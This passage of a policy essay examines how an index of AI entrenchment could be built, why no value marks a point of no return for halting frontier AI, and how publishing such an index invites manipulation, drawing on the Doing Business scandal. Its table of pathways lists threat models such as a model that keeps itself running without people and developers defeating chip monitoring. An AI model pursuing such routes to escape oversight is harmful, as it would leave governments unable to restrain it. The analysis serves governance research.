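score = capex^0.2 × revenue^0.2 × business use^0.6

The table leaves out geometric averages of min-max scores because all three series score 0 in 2023. The average would start at zero, so its growth rate from that date would be undefined.

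| Scaling | Weights | Average | End of 2025 | Latest | Rise since end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | Equal | Arithmetic | 51 | 100 | 49 points |
| Min-max | Favouring use | Arithmetic | 60 | 100 | 40 points |
| Growth | Equal | Arithmetic | 632 | 2,137 | 238% |
| Growth | Equal | Geometric | 425 | 823 | 94% |
| Growth | Favouring use | Arithmetic | 459 | 1,375 | 199% |
| Growth | Favouring use | Geometric | 314 | 497 | 58% |
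| Growth relative to GDP | Equal | Arithmetic | 578 | 1,879 | 225% |
| Growth relative to GDP | Equal | Geometric | 397 | 753 | 90% |
| Growth relative to GDP | Favouring use | Arithmetic | 427 | 1,221 | 186% |
| Growth relative to GDP | Favouring use | Geometric | 302 | 471 | 56% |

The same data can therefore give a score that has risen about fivefold or 21-fold since 2023, depending on how the index is calculated. The rise since the end of 2025 ranges from 56% to 238%. Changing the average affects the results most, followed by changing the weights and then dividing by GDP.

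These differences could reverse a decision if a government treated the score as the cost of a halt, which it should not do because none of the three series measures that cost. Suppose the government sees even odds that a halt will prove necessary and expects the latest rise in the score to repeat while it waits. Waiting costs less on average than halting now if the cost of a halt less than doubles. With equal weights, the geometric score rises by 94%, which favours waiting, and the arithmetic score rises by 238%, which favours halting now.

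The geometric average is better for growth-scaled series in different units because the arithmetic score's growth depends on the base year. Moving the base from 2023 to the end of 2025 reduces the arithmetic score's rise since the end of 2025 from 238% to 125%, while the geometric score rises by 94% with either base. The geometric average still depends on the weights.

Revenue supplies 84% of the latest arithmetic score even when its weight is only 20%, so the weights don't control the score as their designer might expect. Revenue also depends on prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. If a developer halved its prices and customers used the same amount of AI, a score dominated by revenue would show a large fall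 in dependence.

The break in the business-use series affects the score most when that series has the largest weight. Without a correction for the break, the latest geometric score would be 707 instead of 497 with weights that favour use, and about 1,000 instead of 823 with equal weights. The 2023 value is also approximate, and if 4% of businesses used AI that year instead of 5%, the equally weighted geometric score would be 887 instead of 823.

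Four dates are too few to judge whether growth is speeding up. Combined revenue more than quadrupled in the nine months after the end of 2025, faster than in any full year in the table. It was about $55 billion at the end of March 2026, according to You and Bye, so growth slowed from about 83% in the first quarter to about 48% a quarter until September. A yearly index would miss this slowdown and suggest acceleration.

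### If capex falls by 40%

Suppose over the next year the four companies cut capex by 40%, from $643 billion to $386 billion, while revenue and business use stay the same. Customers would depend on AI as much as before, but every score would fall.

| Score | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, growth scaling, equal weights, arithmetic | 2,137 | 2,081 | −3% |
| Single score, growth scaling, equal weights, geometric | 823 | 694 | −16% |
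| Single score, min-max scaling, equal weights, arithmetic | 100 | 82 | −18% |
| Leading score: growth in capex | 415 | 249 | −40% |
| Lagging score: growth in revenue and business use, geometric | 1,160 | 1,160 | 0% |

Someone who saw only the geometric score could conclude that AI had become 16% less entrenched. The separate scores show that companies were building less while customers relied on AI as much as before. If the cut lasted, dependence might grow more slowly in later years, or customers might make do with existing data centres. The leading score's 40% fall would mean only that construction had slowed, since the companies would still be spending more than in 2024 and adding capacity.

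A single score could also hide the fall completely, and even rise, if revenue grew strongly in the same year. In the equally weighted arithmetic version, an extra $3.5 billion of annualised revenue, about a third of what Anthropic added in October 2026, would offset the $257 billion cut in capex. In the geometric version, revenue would have to rise by 67% to offset the cut, less than it rose in the first quarter of 2026.

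Adding up capex over four quarters creates a further delay. If quarterly capex fell by 40%, from $210 billion to $126 billion, the four-quarter total would at first fall only from $643 billion to $641 billion, because the new quarter would replace one of about $128 billion. After a full year at the lower rate, the total would have fallen by 22%. A leading score should therefore use single quarters, each compared with the same quarter a year earlier to allow for seasonal patterns.

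Collecting the data too early can produce the opposite error, a false slump, because a quarter's total looks low if one company has yet to report. In *Hyperscaler capital expenditure, quarterly*, Poleg avoids this by waiting until all five hyperscalers have filed their accounts. Poleg's totals include Oracle, so they would suit a permanent index better than the four-company totals.

The leading score also needs signals other than capex. Rijo reports that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A cut in hyperscaler capex would not cancel them. Another signal is the Census Bureau's survey question on whether businesses expect to use AI within six months. TechInformed, citing a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, says just over 20% expected to in late 2025, and about 21% were using it by the second quarter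 of 2026. Forecasts were less accurate in 2023, when businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months and it grew by 14%. Still, this series would show whether customers still planned to adopt AI if companies built fewer data centres.

The example supports publishing the raw figures beside separate leading and lagging scores, with a fixed base year and clear marks where a survey question changes. Its values don't show whether a halt is feasible, because none of the three series measures whether a government has the votes to order a halt, the legal authority to enforce it or enough inspectors to check compliance. The method sets the growth scores to 100 in 2023, so that value doesn't mean a halt would have been easy then, and a rise to 497 or 2,137 doesn't show that one has become impossible.

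## Whether any value could mark a point of no return

People who warn of a point of no return for AI can mean that no government could still enforce a halt, that a halt would cost more than governments are willing to bear, or that it would come too late to prevent the harm that was the reason for it. An entrenchment index is directly relevant only to the second meaning.

Each of these can happen without the others. If researchers learnt to train frontier models on a few gaming computers, nobody could enforce a halt, even one that cost almost nothing. If a model that could design a dangerous virus leaked onto the internet, governments could still stop the training of new models, but people would keep copies of the leaked one. If most pensions depended on AI shares, governments might still be able to enforce a halt in time, but no finance minister would accept it.

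In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2020) defines the point of no return more broadly, as the day on which people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. In practice, their influence would probably decline over a long period. The decline could begin when a developer finishes training a dangerous system, or years earlier, so Kokotajlo expects the point of no return to come before AI speeds up world economic growth. An entrenchment index would change sooner than economic growth because it includes contracts and construction, but its value could still look unremarkable when the point of no return is reached.

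### When a halt would come too late

Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *The point of no return for climate action*, define that point as the latest year in which the world can start cutting emissions and still keep warming in 2100 below a target with a chosen probability. They built a simple model of carbon dioxide and temperature, with random variation that matches the spread of results among large climate models, and ran it many times for different starting years. If cuts that begin in 2035 keep at least 67% of the runs below two degrees, and cuts that begin any later do not, the point of no return is 2035.

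The date of a climate point of no return depends on physics and on three choices: the temperature target, how much risk of missing it people accept, and how fast emissions can fall once cuts begin.

| How fast clean energy replaces fossil fuels | 1.5 degrees, 67% probability | 2 degrees, 67% probability | 2 degrees, 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points a year | 2018 | 2035 | 2022 |
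| 5 percentage points a year | 2027 | 2045 | 2032 |
| All at once | 2034 | 2051 | 2038 |

For the two-degree target alone, the dates range from 2022 to 2051. Errors in the physics matter less. When Aengenheyster and colleagues changed individual climate parameters by 10%, the date moved by at most eight years, and usually much less. Removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air late in the century would delay the 2035 deadline to 2042.

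Missing the deadline does not make failure certain. If the slowest of these transitions began in 2040 instead of 2035, the chance of staying below two degrees would fall from 67% to 47%. Because we can observe only one course of the climate, and its temperature fluctuates from year to year, Aengenheyster and colleagues expect people to recognise only in hindsight that a threshold has been crossed.

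An AI version would need a named harm, an accepted risk and an estimate of how long a halt takes to enforce. Suppose, as an invented example, that forecasters see a 10% chance that someone will have trained a dangerous model by the end of 2028, and a one-in-three chance by the end of 2030. The latest date to order a halt would then be:

| Accepted chance of being too late | If enforcement takes one year | If enforcement takes three years |
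|---|---|---|
| 10% | End of 2027 | End of 2025, already past |
| One in three | End of 2029 | End of 2027 |

Revenue and usage figures would not help with any of these inputs. Chip spending might improve the forecast a little, since it shows how much computing power developers will have.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) works out a related problem mathematically, with a limit on how dangerous AI development may be at any moment and a deadline for finishing it. A pause has to begin before the danger exceeds the limit, last long enough for safety research to make resumed development acceptable, and end before the developer's lead runs out. During the pause the danger falls exponentially:

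danger after v months = danger at the start × e^(−m × v)

Here m is the speed of safety research. If research halves the danger every year, reducing it to an eighth takes three years. In one of the paper's cases, even an immediate pause would need to last 35.5 months, but the lead allows only 12 months, so no pause of this kind would work.

Depending on these conditions, a pause can come too early to achieve its aim or too late. This fits Amodei's view that a pause made little sense in 2023.

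### Why the cost alone cannot give a threshold

The main argument against a threshold of affordability has three premises:

1. A government orders a halt when its willingness to bear the cost exceeds the cost.
2. An entrenchment index measures the cost but not the willingness.
3. Willingness can rise or fall sharply while the cost stays the same.

If all three are true, no fixed value of the index separates possible halts from impossible ones.

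The first premise is a simplification, because a government also needs legal authority, inspectors and usually the cooperation of other countries. But these requirements only make it harder to tell from a single number whether a halt is possible.

One might object to the second premise because entrenchment, as defined earlier, includes political resistance. That resistance would weaken if voters became frightened of AI, so the index would already reflect part of the change in willingness. But the resistance that lobbyists and investors put up is different from the value that a government itself places on a halt. A president might face no opposition and still think a halt would do more harm than good. An index that included the president's opinion could fall by half overnight even though nobody had become less dependent on AI.

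The third premise has the most evidence. Scher and colleagues think the United States and China are not yet worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt, so the obstacle today is a lack of willingness. Barnett likewise doubts that world leaders would accept intrusive inspections now, but thinks they might if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of their nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mutual distrust. And in early 2020, governments around the world closed schools, shops and borders within weeks, measures few would have considered that January.

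Willingness to halt can change so much because it depends on the estimated risk. Suppose a government believes that further training has a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of damage, and that a halt would remove this risk. A halt is then worth $500 billion to it. If an accident raises the government's estimate to 10%, a halt is worth $5 trillion. New evidence can change the estimate tenfold in a week, while the cost of a halt usually changes only as fast as companies build data centres and customers adopt AI.

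The following invented history shows the consequence for a threshold.

| Year | Cost of a halt | What the government would bear | Does it order a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $100 billion | $40 billion | No |
| 2029, after an AI disaster | $200 billion | $300 billion | Yes |
| 2031, after a stock market crash | $150 billion | $90 billion | No |

The government orders a halt only when it would cost the most, at $200 billion, and not at $100 billion or $150 billion. A rule that called halts possible below some cost would fail, because any cut-off high enough to include $200 billion would also include the two lower costs.

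A defender of thresholds could reply that cost still matters if willingness moves within known bounds. Suppose willingness is always between $50 billion and $300 billion and every amount in between is equally likely. A government would then always be willing to pay for a halt that cost less than $50 billion and never for one that cost more than $300 billion. In between, the chance that it would be willing falls steadily:

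chance = (300 − cost) / (300 − 50)

The chance is 80% at a cost of $100 billion and 40% at $200 billion. A rise in the index would be bad news for supporters of a halt, even though no value between the two bounds is a threshold.

This reply is correct, but nobody knows the bounds, and the upper one may be very high. At the peak of the Second World War, the United States devoted around 40% of its annual output to the military. The same share of today's output would be about $13 trillion a year. The hyperscalers' debts and commitments come to just over $4 trillion, and a frontier halt would destroy only part of what that money buys. A government that believed its country's survival was at stake could probably afford a frontier halt at any cost that now seems plausible.

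Cost probably matters more for keeping a halt in force than for starting one. A frightened legislature might approve a five-year halt in a month and repeal it a year later if people were less afraid but losses continued. The relevant cost at that point would be the cost of the remaining four years, since a repeal could not recover earlier losses.

### How economists set warning thresholds

Economists have set warning thresholds for financial crises by studying many past ones. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, proposed a system that warns of a possible currency crisis within the next 24 months when an indicator, such as a country's exports, passes a set level. A currency crisis is a sharp fall in the exchange rate, the central bank's foreign reserves or both.

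To choose each threshold, they compared warnings with what happened next and found the level with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = (share of quiet months with a false warning) / (share of pre-crisis months with a correct warning)

An indicator with a ratio of 1 is useless, because it gives warnings as often before quiet periods as before crises. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable*, re-estimated the system on data for 23 countries from 1970 to April 1995. The best indicator, the real exchange rate's deviation from its trend, had a ratio of 0.25, with data on 70 crises. The system's later composite version weights each indicator by one divided by its ratio, so the weights also come from the track record.

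The Asian financial crisis of 1997 was the real test of the thresholds because it began after the period used to set them. Berg and Pattillo counted a warning whenever the composite's crisis probability exceeded 25%. The table shows how many of the 460 monthly observations fell into each group.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 31 | 52 |
| No warning | 91 | 286 |

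The system missed three-quarters of the pre-crisis months, and a crisis followed only 37% of its warnings. That was still better than guesswork, because a crisis followed only 24% of the months without a warning. Raising the cut-off to 50% left six warnings, five of them correct, but the system then missed 117 of the 122 pre-crisis months. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work*, tested a similar system and found that it often missed crises or predicted ones that never came. She recommends using it as a diagnostic tool alongside ordinary monitoring of each country.

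Thresholds for banking crises have a better record. The Basel Committee's guidelines use the credit gap, the amount by which private debt, as a percentage of GDP, exceeds its long-term trend. Under the guidelines, regulators should consider making banks build up extra capital when the gap reaches 2 percentage points, and the requirement reaches its maximum at 10. *Total credit as an early warning indicator for systemic banking crises* (Drehmann, 2013) tested these thresholds on 33 crises in 39 economies. A gap above 2 points preceded 91% of the crises by three years or less, and a gap above 10 preceded 70%. The published noise-to-signal ratios imply false warnings in about 44% of quiet periods at the lower threshold and 15% at the higher one.

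The choice between the two thresholds depends on whether a missed crisis or a false warning does more harm. The choice of data also mattered in Drehmann's test, where a gap above 10 gave warning of just 48% of crises when the gap included only bank lending. Even a long record leaves some questions open. Kauko and Tölö (2019), in *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap*, used almost 150 years of data from 15 countries and concluded that the usual method of calculating the trend needed a very different setting.

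No comparable record exists for AI. No government has ordered a worldwide halt to frontier development, so there are no cases in which a halt failed because the cost was too high. Without such cases, the noise-to-signal ratio can't be calculated, because it divides by the share of past events that the indicator predicted. Even the Conference Board's leading index, which economists can check against several recessions, gave a false warning in 2022. Azhar's red gauges also draw on past events, in their case earlier investment booms.

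An index builder could instead study attempts to restrict other technologies. This might show which kinds of opposition tend to defeat a ban, but it would not provide a threshold for the index. Berg and Pattillo doubt whether even currency crises are similar enough across countries and decades to support general rules. A ban on a refrigerant or a pesticide differs from a halt to AI training much more than a currency crisis in Thailand differs from one in Mexico.

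### Slower recovery as a warning sign

Another approach is to look for warning signs in a system's behaviour before it changes abruptly. Such a system is like a ball in a bowl. When the bowl is steep, the ball quickly rolls back to the bottom after a push. If the bowl gradually flattens, the ball takes longer to return, and eventually a small push can send it over the edge. Scientists call this slower recovery "critical slowing down".

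They can measure it without knowing what shape the bowl has. In a simple version:

distance from normal next month = ρ × distance from normal this month + new shocks

If ρ is 0.5, one-eighth of a shock remains after three months, compared with almost three-quarters if ρ is 0.9. Shocks also accumulate more at the higher value, so shocks of the same size produce about four times the variance (how widely the series fluctuates). A rise in ρ or in the variance may therefore be a sign that the system is losing stability.

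This is hard to interpret when applied to AI. If AI investment took longer to recover after each fall in share prices, that would suggest an unstable boom, and so less entrenchment. To detect that a halt was about to become impossible, researchers would need a long data series measuring the ability to halt AI, and nobody has one.

The climate research also shows how unreliable such forecasts can be. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, predicted that the system of currents carrying warm water north through the Atlantic would collapse between 2037 and 2109, with 95% confidence if their model was approximately right.

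Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's method and two others on 10,000 simulated series from a system that could not collapse. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's method gave a collapse date for every series, the second method for about three-quarters of them, and the third, which allows for changes in the pattern of shocks, for about half.

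Ben-Yami and colleagues then applied Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's method to other records of sea temperature. The predicted collapse moved from the 2000s to the 3000s, and with a different way of estimating the current's strength it moved past the year 4700. Once they allowed for the uncertainty in the observations, the range ran from 2050 to never. They identify three sources of error, each of which would also affect an AI index:

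- **The model may be wrong.** The methods assume that the pressure on the system will keep growing at a steady rate. AI spending has not grown steadily, and a crash could reverse it.
- **One series may not represent the whole system.** Sea temperature in one region is an imperfect guide to an ocean current, and capex is an imperfect guide to dependence on AI.
- **Changes in the data can look like changes in the system.** Sparse early temperature records led researchers to fill gaps in ways that made the early ocean look calmer than it was. The Census Bureau's new question about AI use could produce an equally false signal.

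Ben-Yami and colleagues consider it much easier to detect that a system has lost stability than to predict when it will collapse. An AI index might one day detect a similar loss of stability by showing that recovery times had changed. But climate researchers have about 150 years of temperature data and still cannot give a useful date for a collapse, and the AI boom has produced fewer than 20 quarters of data.

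*Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) adds that forecasts of man-made climate tipping need an especially strong theory because nobody can check them against earlier cases. A fast-changing system can also tip before it reaches the threshold that would apply if conditions changed slowly. Both problems are at least as serious for AI, because there is no accepted theory of how societies become unable to give up a technology, and AI changes much faster than the climate.

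The warning signs don't always appear, even when researchers have many past events to study. Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019), in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, examined brain recordings from 28 people and found no sign of slower recovery before 105 seizures. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a large analysis of field data in which researchers could rarely detect thresholds. Living systems vary and adapt, so many of them may change gradually. Dependence on AI could also grow gradually, in which case there would be no tipping point to find.

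### Barnett's fifteen pathways

Barnett asks what could take away governments' ability to restrain AI. He describes fifteen ways in which a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose could become much harder or impossible to carry out, and grades how difficult each would be to reverse.

| Group | Pathway | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Governments cannot find existing AI chips | Difficult |
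| Hardware | Governments cannot track the production of new chips | Difficult |
| Hardware | Developers or states defeat the monitoring of chips | Possible |
| Training limits | Developers can train one model across many small sites | Difficult |
| Training limits | Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed | Almost impossible |
| Training limits | New methods need far less training, or improve models by running them for longer | Almost impossible |
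| Training limits | Restrictions on research fail | Difficult |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Someone publishes or steals such a model | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Someone releases a model that can keep itself running without people | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society depends on AI, or the public supports its development | Difficult |
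| Politics | AI companies gain influence | Possible |
| Politics | States refuse international inspections | Possible |
| Politics | States cannot deter or punish violations | Possible |
| Politics | AI development or world power spreads to more countries, or the US and China go to war | Difficult |

Barnett calls a model catastrophically dangerous if, either as it is or after modification, it could cause catastrophic harm or substantially help someone build a model that could. Training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips could run it. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and training leaves many copies on different machines. No known method would let a developer prove to a rival country that it had deleted every copy. Governments would then have to monitor every small cluster that could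 run the model, which is much harder than monitoring training.

Progress in algorithms is almost impossible to reverse because people cannot unlearn it. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP to train today, 100 times the treaty's limit of 10^24. Developers could train it within the limit after about four years at the slowest estimated rate, or about 13 months at the fastest. The treaty's members could lower the limit, but this would work only until a dangerous model no longer needed a data centre large enough for inspectors to find.

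The pathways also reinforce one another. In Barnett's table of connections, eight of the other fourteen pathways could lead directly to the development of a dangerous model. Societal dependence, which is not one of the eight, would worsen both the effects of developing or releasing such a model and the problem of states refusing inspections.

An entrenchment index would mainly measure societal dependence, and its lobbying data would cover part of the companies' influence. Barnett rates dependence as difficult to reverse and company influence as reversible. The index would measure none of the five pathways that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse, so it could fall during a crash in AI shares while a researcher published an algorithm that made the treaty unenforceable.

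The grades are Barnett's judgements, not measurements, and they depend on the kind of treaty. An algorithm that made a limit on training ineffective might not do the same to a system that licensed every AI chip, though such a system would be far more intrusive. But the basic distinction is convincing, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, while a company can retrain its staff to work without AI, even if it takes years.

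Barnett concludes that no reliable indicator precedes a point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until it is trained, so governments may recognise a threshold only after passing it. This goes slightly too far if it means that governments would have no warning. They could estimate how many chips are missing and how quickly algorithms are improving, which would show whether the danger was growing even if nobody knew the limit.

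### Acting early and acting too soon

Barnett advises governments to act early because reliable warnings may never come. The recommended steps are to track existing chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor how data centres use their chips, follow what new models can do, and begin talks between the United States and China. These steps would keep a halt possible without imposing one. Barnett calls their cost relatively small but gives no figure.

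Scher and colleagues go further, arguing that governments should limit training now because nobody can predict when dangerous abilities will appear. They think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might be too short.

Economists have studied a similar choice in climate policy. *When to Bite the Bullet* (2013) models the best time to pay for a reduction in global warming. When the future damage was certain, the best time was 53 years away. Uncertainty made it later, because people who wait can learn more before spending the money. With the paper's figures, never acting led to less expected damage than acting immediately. But the paper rejects this as a guide to policy, because an average is a poor way to manage a risk to human survival.

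Waiting for evidence is also much less valuable if the evidence arrives too late to act on. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for measures that are cheap, easy to cancel and useful only if they are in place beforehand. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that a halt will prove necessary. Preparation costs $5 billion and makes a necessary halt 10 percentage points more likely to succeed. An immediate halt costs $100 billion and makes success 30 points more likely.

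- Preparation makes the difference in 20% × 10% = 2% of cases, so it is worthwhile if a successful halt would prevent more than $250 billion of harm.
- An immediate halt makes the difference in 20% × 30% = 6% of cases, so it is worthwhile if the harm exceeds about $1.7 trillion.

Someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction would support both, while someone who expects an expensive but recoverable accident might support only the preparation.

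Acting too soon has other drawbacks that these figures don't include. A halt would delay medicines and other benefits from better models. If no danger had appeared before it ended, voters might not support another. Research could also be hard to restart, as opponents of a pause who fear an AI winter have argued.

Preparation also has drawbacks. Barnett suggests making chips easier to track by limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power from large cloud companies. Inspectors would have fewer sites to visit, but those companies would gain customers and probably political influence, which is another of Barnett's fifteen pathways. A register of chips would avoid this problem, but it would not work for chips that smugglers had already hidden.

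Barnett's advice is persuasive for tracking chips, research on monitoring and diplomacy, because a government would lose little if these proved unnecessary. It is a much weaker argument for an immediate halt. If the absence of warning signs were enough to justify a halt, it would have been enough in 2015 too. Halting now has to be justified by evidence about the danger itself.

### What could credibly be published

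Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, criticise the language of tipping points for creating urgency without giving people a useful basis for action. An AI index with a point of no return set at, say, 500 would have the same fault, because a government could not learn from it what a halt would cost, who would pay or what had changed between 499 and 500.

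A publisher could instead give a range for what a specific kind of halt would cost on particular dates. The figures in this example are invented and follow the earlier calculation of future costs.

| Five-year worldwide halt to training runs above 10^24 FLOP | Cost if ordered at the end of 2026 | Cost if ordered at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment continues | $80–120 billion | $200–280 billion |
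| AI investment crashes first | Not applicable | $60–100 billion |

The publisher should state how often it expects the true cost to fall within each range, what the figures leave out and which assumptions affect them most. Political resistance and the cost of a withdrawal would each appear separately. Each government could then compare the range with what it is willing to bear, and repeat the comparison after an accident or a change of leadership without waiting for a new edition.

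Estimates of when a halt would be too late belong in another table, like the one for climate policy, with a separate date for each combination of harm, accepted risk and speed of enforcement. Experts on AI capabilities and verification would have to estimate these dates, because economic data cannot be used to calculate them.

A publisher that still wanted a warning level could tie it to a specific physical task. For example, 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would take about a month to perform 10^24 operations, the treaty's limit for training a model. The level would be crossed when investigators estimated that a country had that many untracked chips in one place, since it could then secretly train a model up to the limit and exceed it soon afterwards. Inspectors would know what to look for, though crossing the level would not prove that a halt had become impossible.

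## How publishing the index could distort it

Once legislators consult an entrenchment index, the companies and governments it covers have a reason to influence it. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Charles Goodhart's original 1975 observation, quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), was that a statistical pattern tends to collapse when somebody uses it for control.

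*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure further does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Suppose a government wants AI to be easier to halt and aims for a lower score. If it narrows its survey question about business use, the score falls and nothing else changes. If it moves data centres into a military programme that publishes no accounts, the score falls but inspectors find it harder to get in. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the harm depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by extreme amounts. This suggests that pursuing a lower entrenchment score could do harm, because the index would miss most military use.

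### How companies and governments could move the score

Companies cannot legally falsify audited accounts, but they have wide freedom over what they announce, when, and how they define it. OpenAI's annualised revenue for September 2026 was either $50 billion or $70 billion, depending largely on the accounting. No company has yet had an entrenchment index to influence, but a company that feared a halt would want a high score, to persuade legislators that a halt would be ruinous. The same company might prefer a low score if competition regulators were investigating it.

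Companies can raise the score most cheaply by announcing plans. In the earlier invented forecast of what a halt would cost in two years, each dollar of announced plans added 7.5 cents and each dollar of signed contracts added 18 cents. A company could therefore add $7.5 billion to the forecast by announcing another $100 billion of data centres, then drop the plan at its next earnings call. If it signed $100 billion of contracts that it could cancel without penalty, it would add $18 billion. The index's builder could reduce this problem by treating such contracts as plans, and by lowering the estimated chance of completion for companies that often abandon projects.

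A company could also bring construction forward before a vote on a halt, so that a halt would cause greater losses. The index would accurately show a rise in entrenchment, but publishing it would have helped cause that rise.

Governments might seek a high score to present as proof of national leadership in AI, although the index measures how painful AI would be to stop. Paying businesses to install chatbots, for example, would raise the share that use AI without making them depend on it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes this as causal Goodhart, in which changing the measure fails to change the goal because the measure does not cause the goal.

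A government that wanted to avoid regulating AI would prefer a low score, because it could then argue that there was still plenty of time to act. It could lower the score by classifying more uses of AI as secret or by asking businesses a narrower question. The wording of the question can matter a lot, since the Census Bureau's change of wording may account for most of the apparent rise in business use during 2025. An index that covered only the United States would at least not rank countries, so governments couldn't compete for a higher place.

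### What happened to Doing Business

The World Bank's Doing Business report shows how this kind of pressure can ruin an index. Each year it ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a business, and by 2019 it covered 190 countries. According to an outside review that the World Bank commissioned (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021, *Doing Business*), some governments made minor technical changes just to improve their rank, and the bank cited the index in support of $15.5 billion of lending.

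In January 2021 the World Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who had altered the data for four countries. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reports that a draft in October 2017 put China 85th, down from 78th, because similar countries had improved more. The bank was then negotiating with its members, including China, for more capital. Aides to its president, Jim Yong Kim, asked staff to recalculate China's rank with Hong Kong's data included, which would have lifted it to 70th. The bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, rejected this for political reasons.

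Staff next considered using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results, but the same rule would have helped other countries too. Instead, they changed three of China's inputs, on starting a business, legal rights and paying taxes. This raised China's score by nearly one point and returned it to 78th place.

The 2020 edition listed the countries that had improved most, and the draft put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Machen and colleagues found that Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index, had staff look for ways to put Saudi Arabia ahead. The staff raised one of its legal scores and reduced the figure for the time its businesses spent on a new tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so they changed its figure as well, though its rank stayed the same. Djankov also had staff leave out three of Azerbaijan's reforms, which lowered its score by nearly two points and took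 it off the list. He defended that decision because he suspected its government of influencing the people who supplied the data.

Staff reported the changes in June 2020. The World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), an internal audit, found that nine of the 15 staff interviewed said they had felt pressure to manipulate data, and eight said they had done so. They had kept quiet for fear of retaliation. In December the World Bank (2020) published corrections but still planned another edition. The corrected results put China 85th, removed Saudi Arabia from the top of the list and restored Azerbaijan to it, according to Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*.

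The World Bank ended its *Doing Business* report on 16 September 2021, the day it released WilmerHale's findings (World Bank, 2021). The investigators found no evidence that Kim had directly ordered improper changes. *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* reports that Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund, disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role.

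### Audit, data access and funding

Changing the formula did not work for China because a formula applies to every country. Staff succeeded by finding inputs that affected only China and were open to reasonable doubt. An entrenchment index would be most vulnerable in similar inputs, such as the estimated chance that a company will complete a contract. Its builder should write down rules for these estimates before anyone sees the score.

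A log of late changes would also help. Staff made 112 changes to three editions of Doing Business after circulating the drafts within the bank. The auditors found that nine lacked a properly documented reason, and those nine were the irregularities that staff had reported. A rule that blocked any late change without a written reason would have drawn attention to those nine and no others. Machen and colleagues also recommend regular independent audits and keeping the rankings within the team until they are final. Kim's aides knew China's rank almost three weeks before publication, which gave them time to press for a better one.

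The World Bank never released the experts' raw answers, so outsiders could not reproduce the scores. Mauricio Cárdenas, who chaired the outside review, argues in *After the 'Doing Business' annual report* (Oman Observer, 2021) that this secrecy and the focus on rankings exposed the index to political pressure. Alfaro and colleagues recommend publishing anonymous answers and the code that combines them, and having a permanent outside board reproduce the results before each release. An entrenchment index would be easier to reproduce because many of its inputs come from company filings that anyone can check.

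The World Bank also depended on the countries it judged for capital, and it sold some of them, including China and Saudi Arabia, advice on improving their scores. Alfaro and colleagues would ban such advice. The publisher of an entrenchment index should likewise refuse money from AI companies and sell them no consulting. But groups that campaign for a halt also have an interest in the result, because a fast-rising score supports their case for acting soon. Long-term grants from several funders, none of whom could see or veto a result before publication, would be safer. They would also be harder to raise, because the people most willing to pay for an index usually want a particular result.

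### The Doomsday Clock

Publishing a score could also change what people think is possible. The best-known index meant to influence people is the Doomsday Clock, which the magazine Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists introduced in 1947. Midnight stands for global catastrophe. In January 2026 the Bulletin's board of experts moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been.

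The board follows figures such as the number of nuclear weapons and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, but it sets the time by judgement rather than by a formula. *Some disagree that it is 100 seconds to midnight* (Vaidyanathan, 2022) describes how a team of Stanford students spent hours in the Bulletin's archives without finding out how events translated into seconds. One student concluded that the board had "put a number for the vibe".

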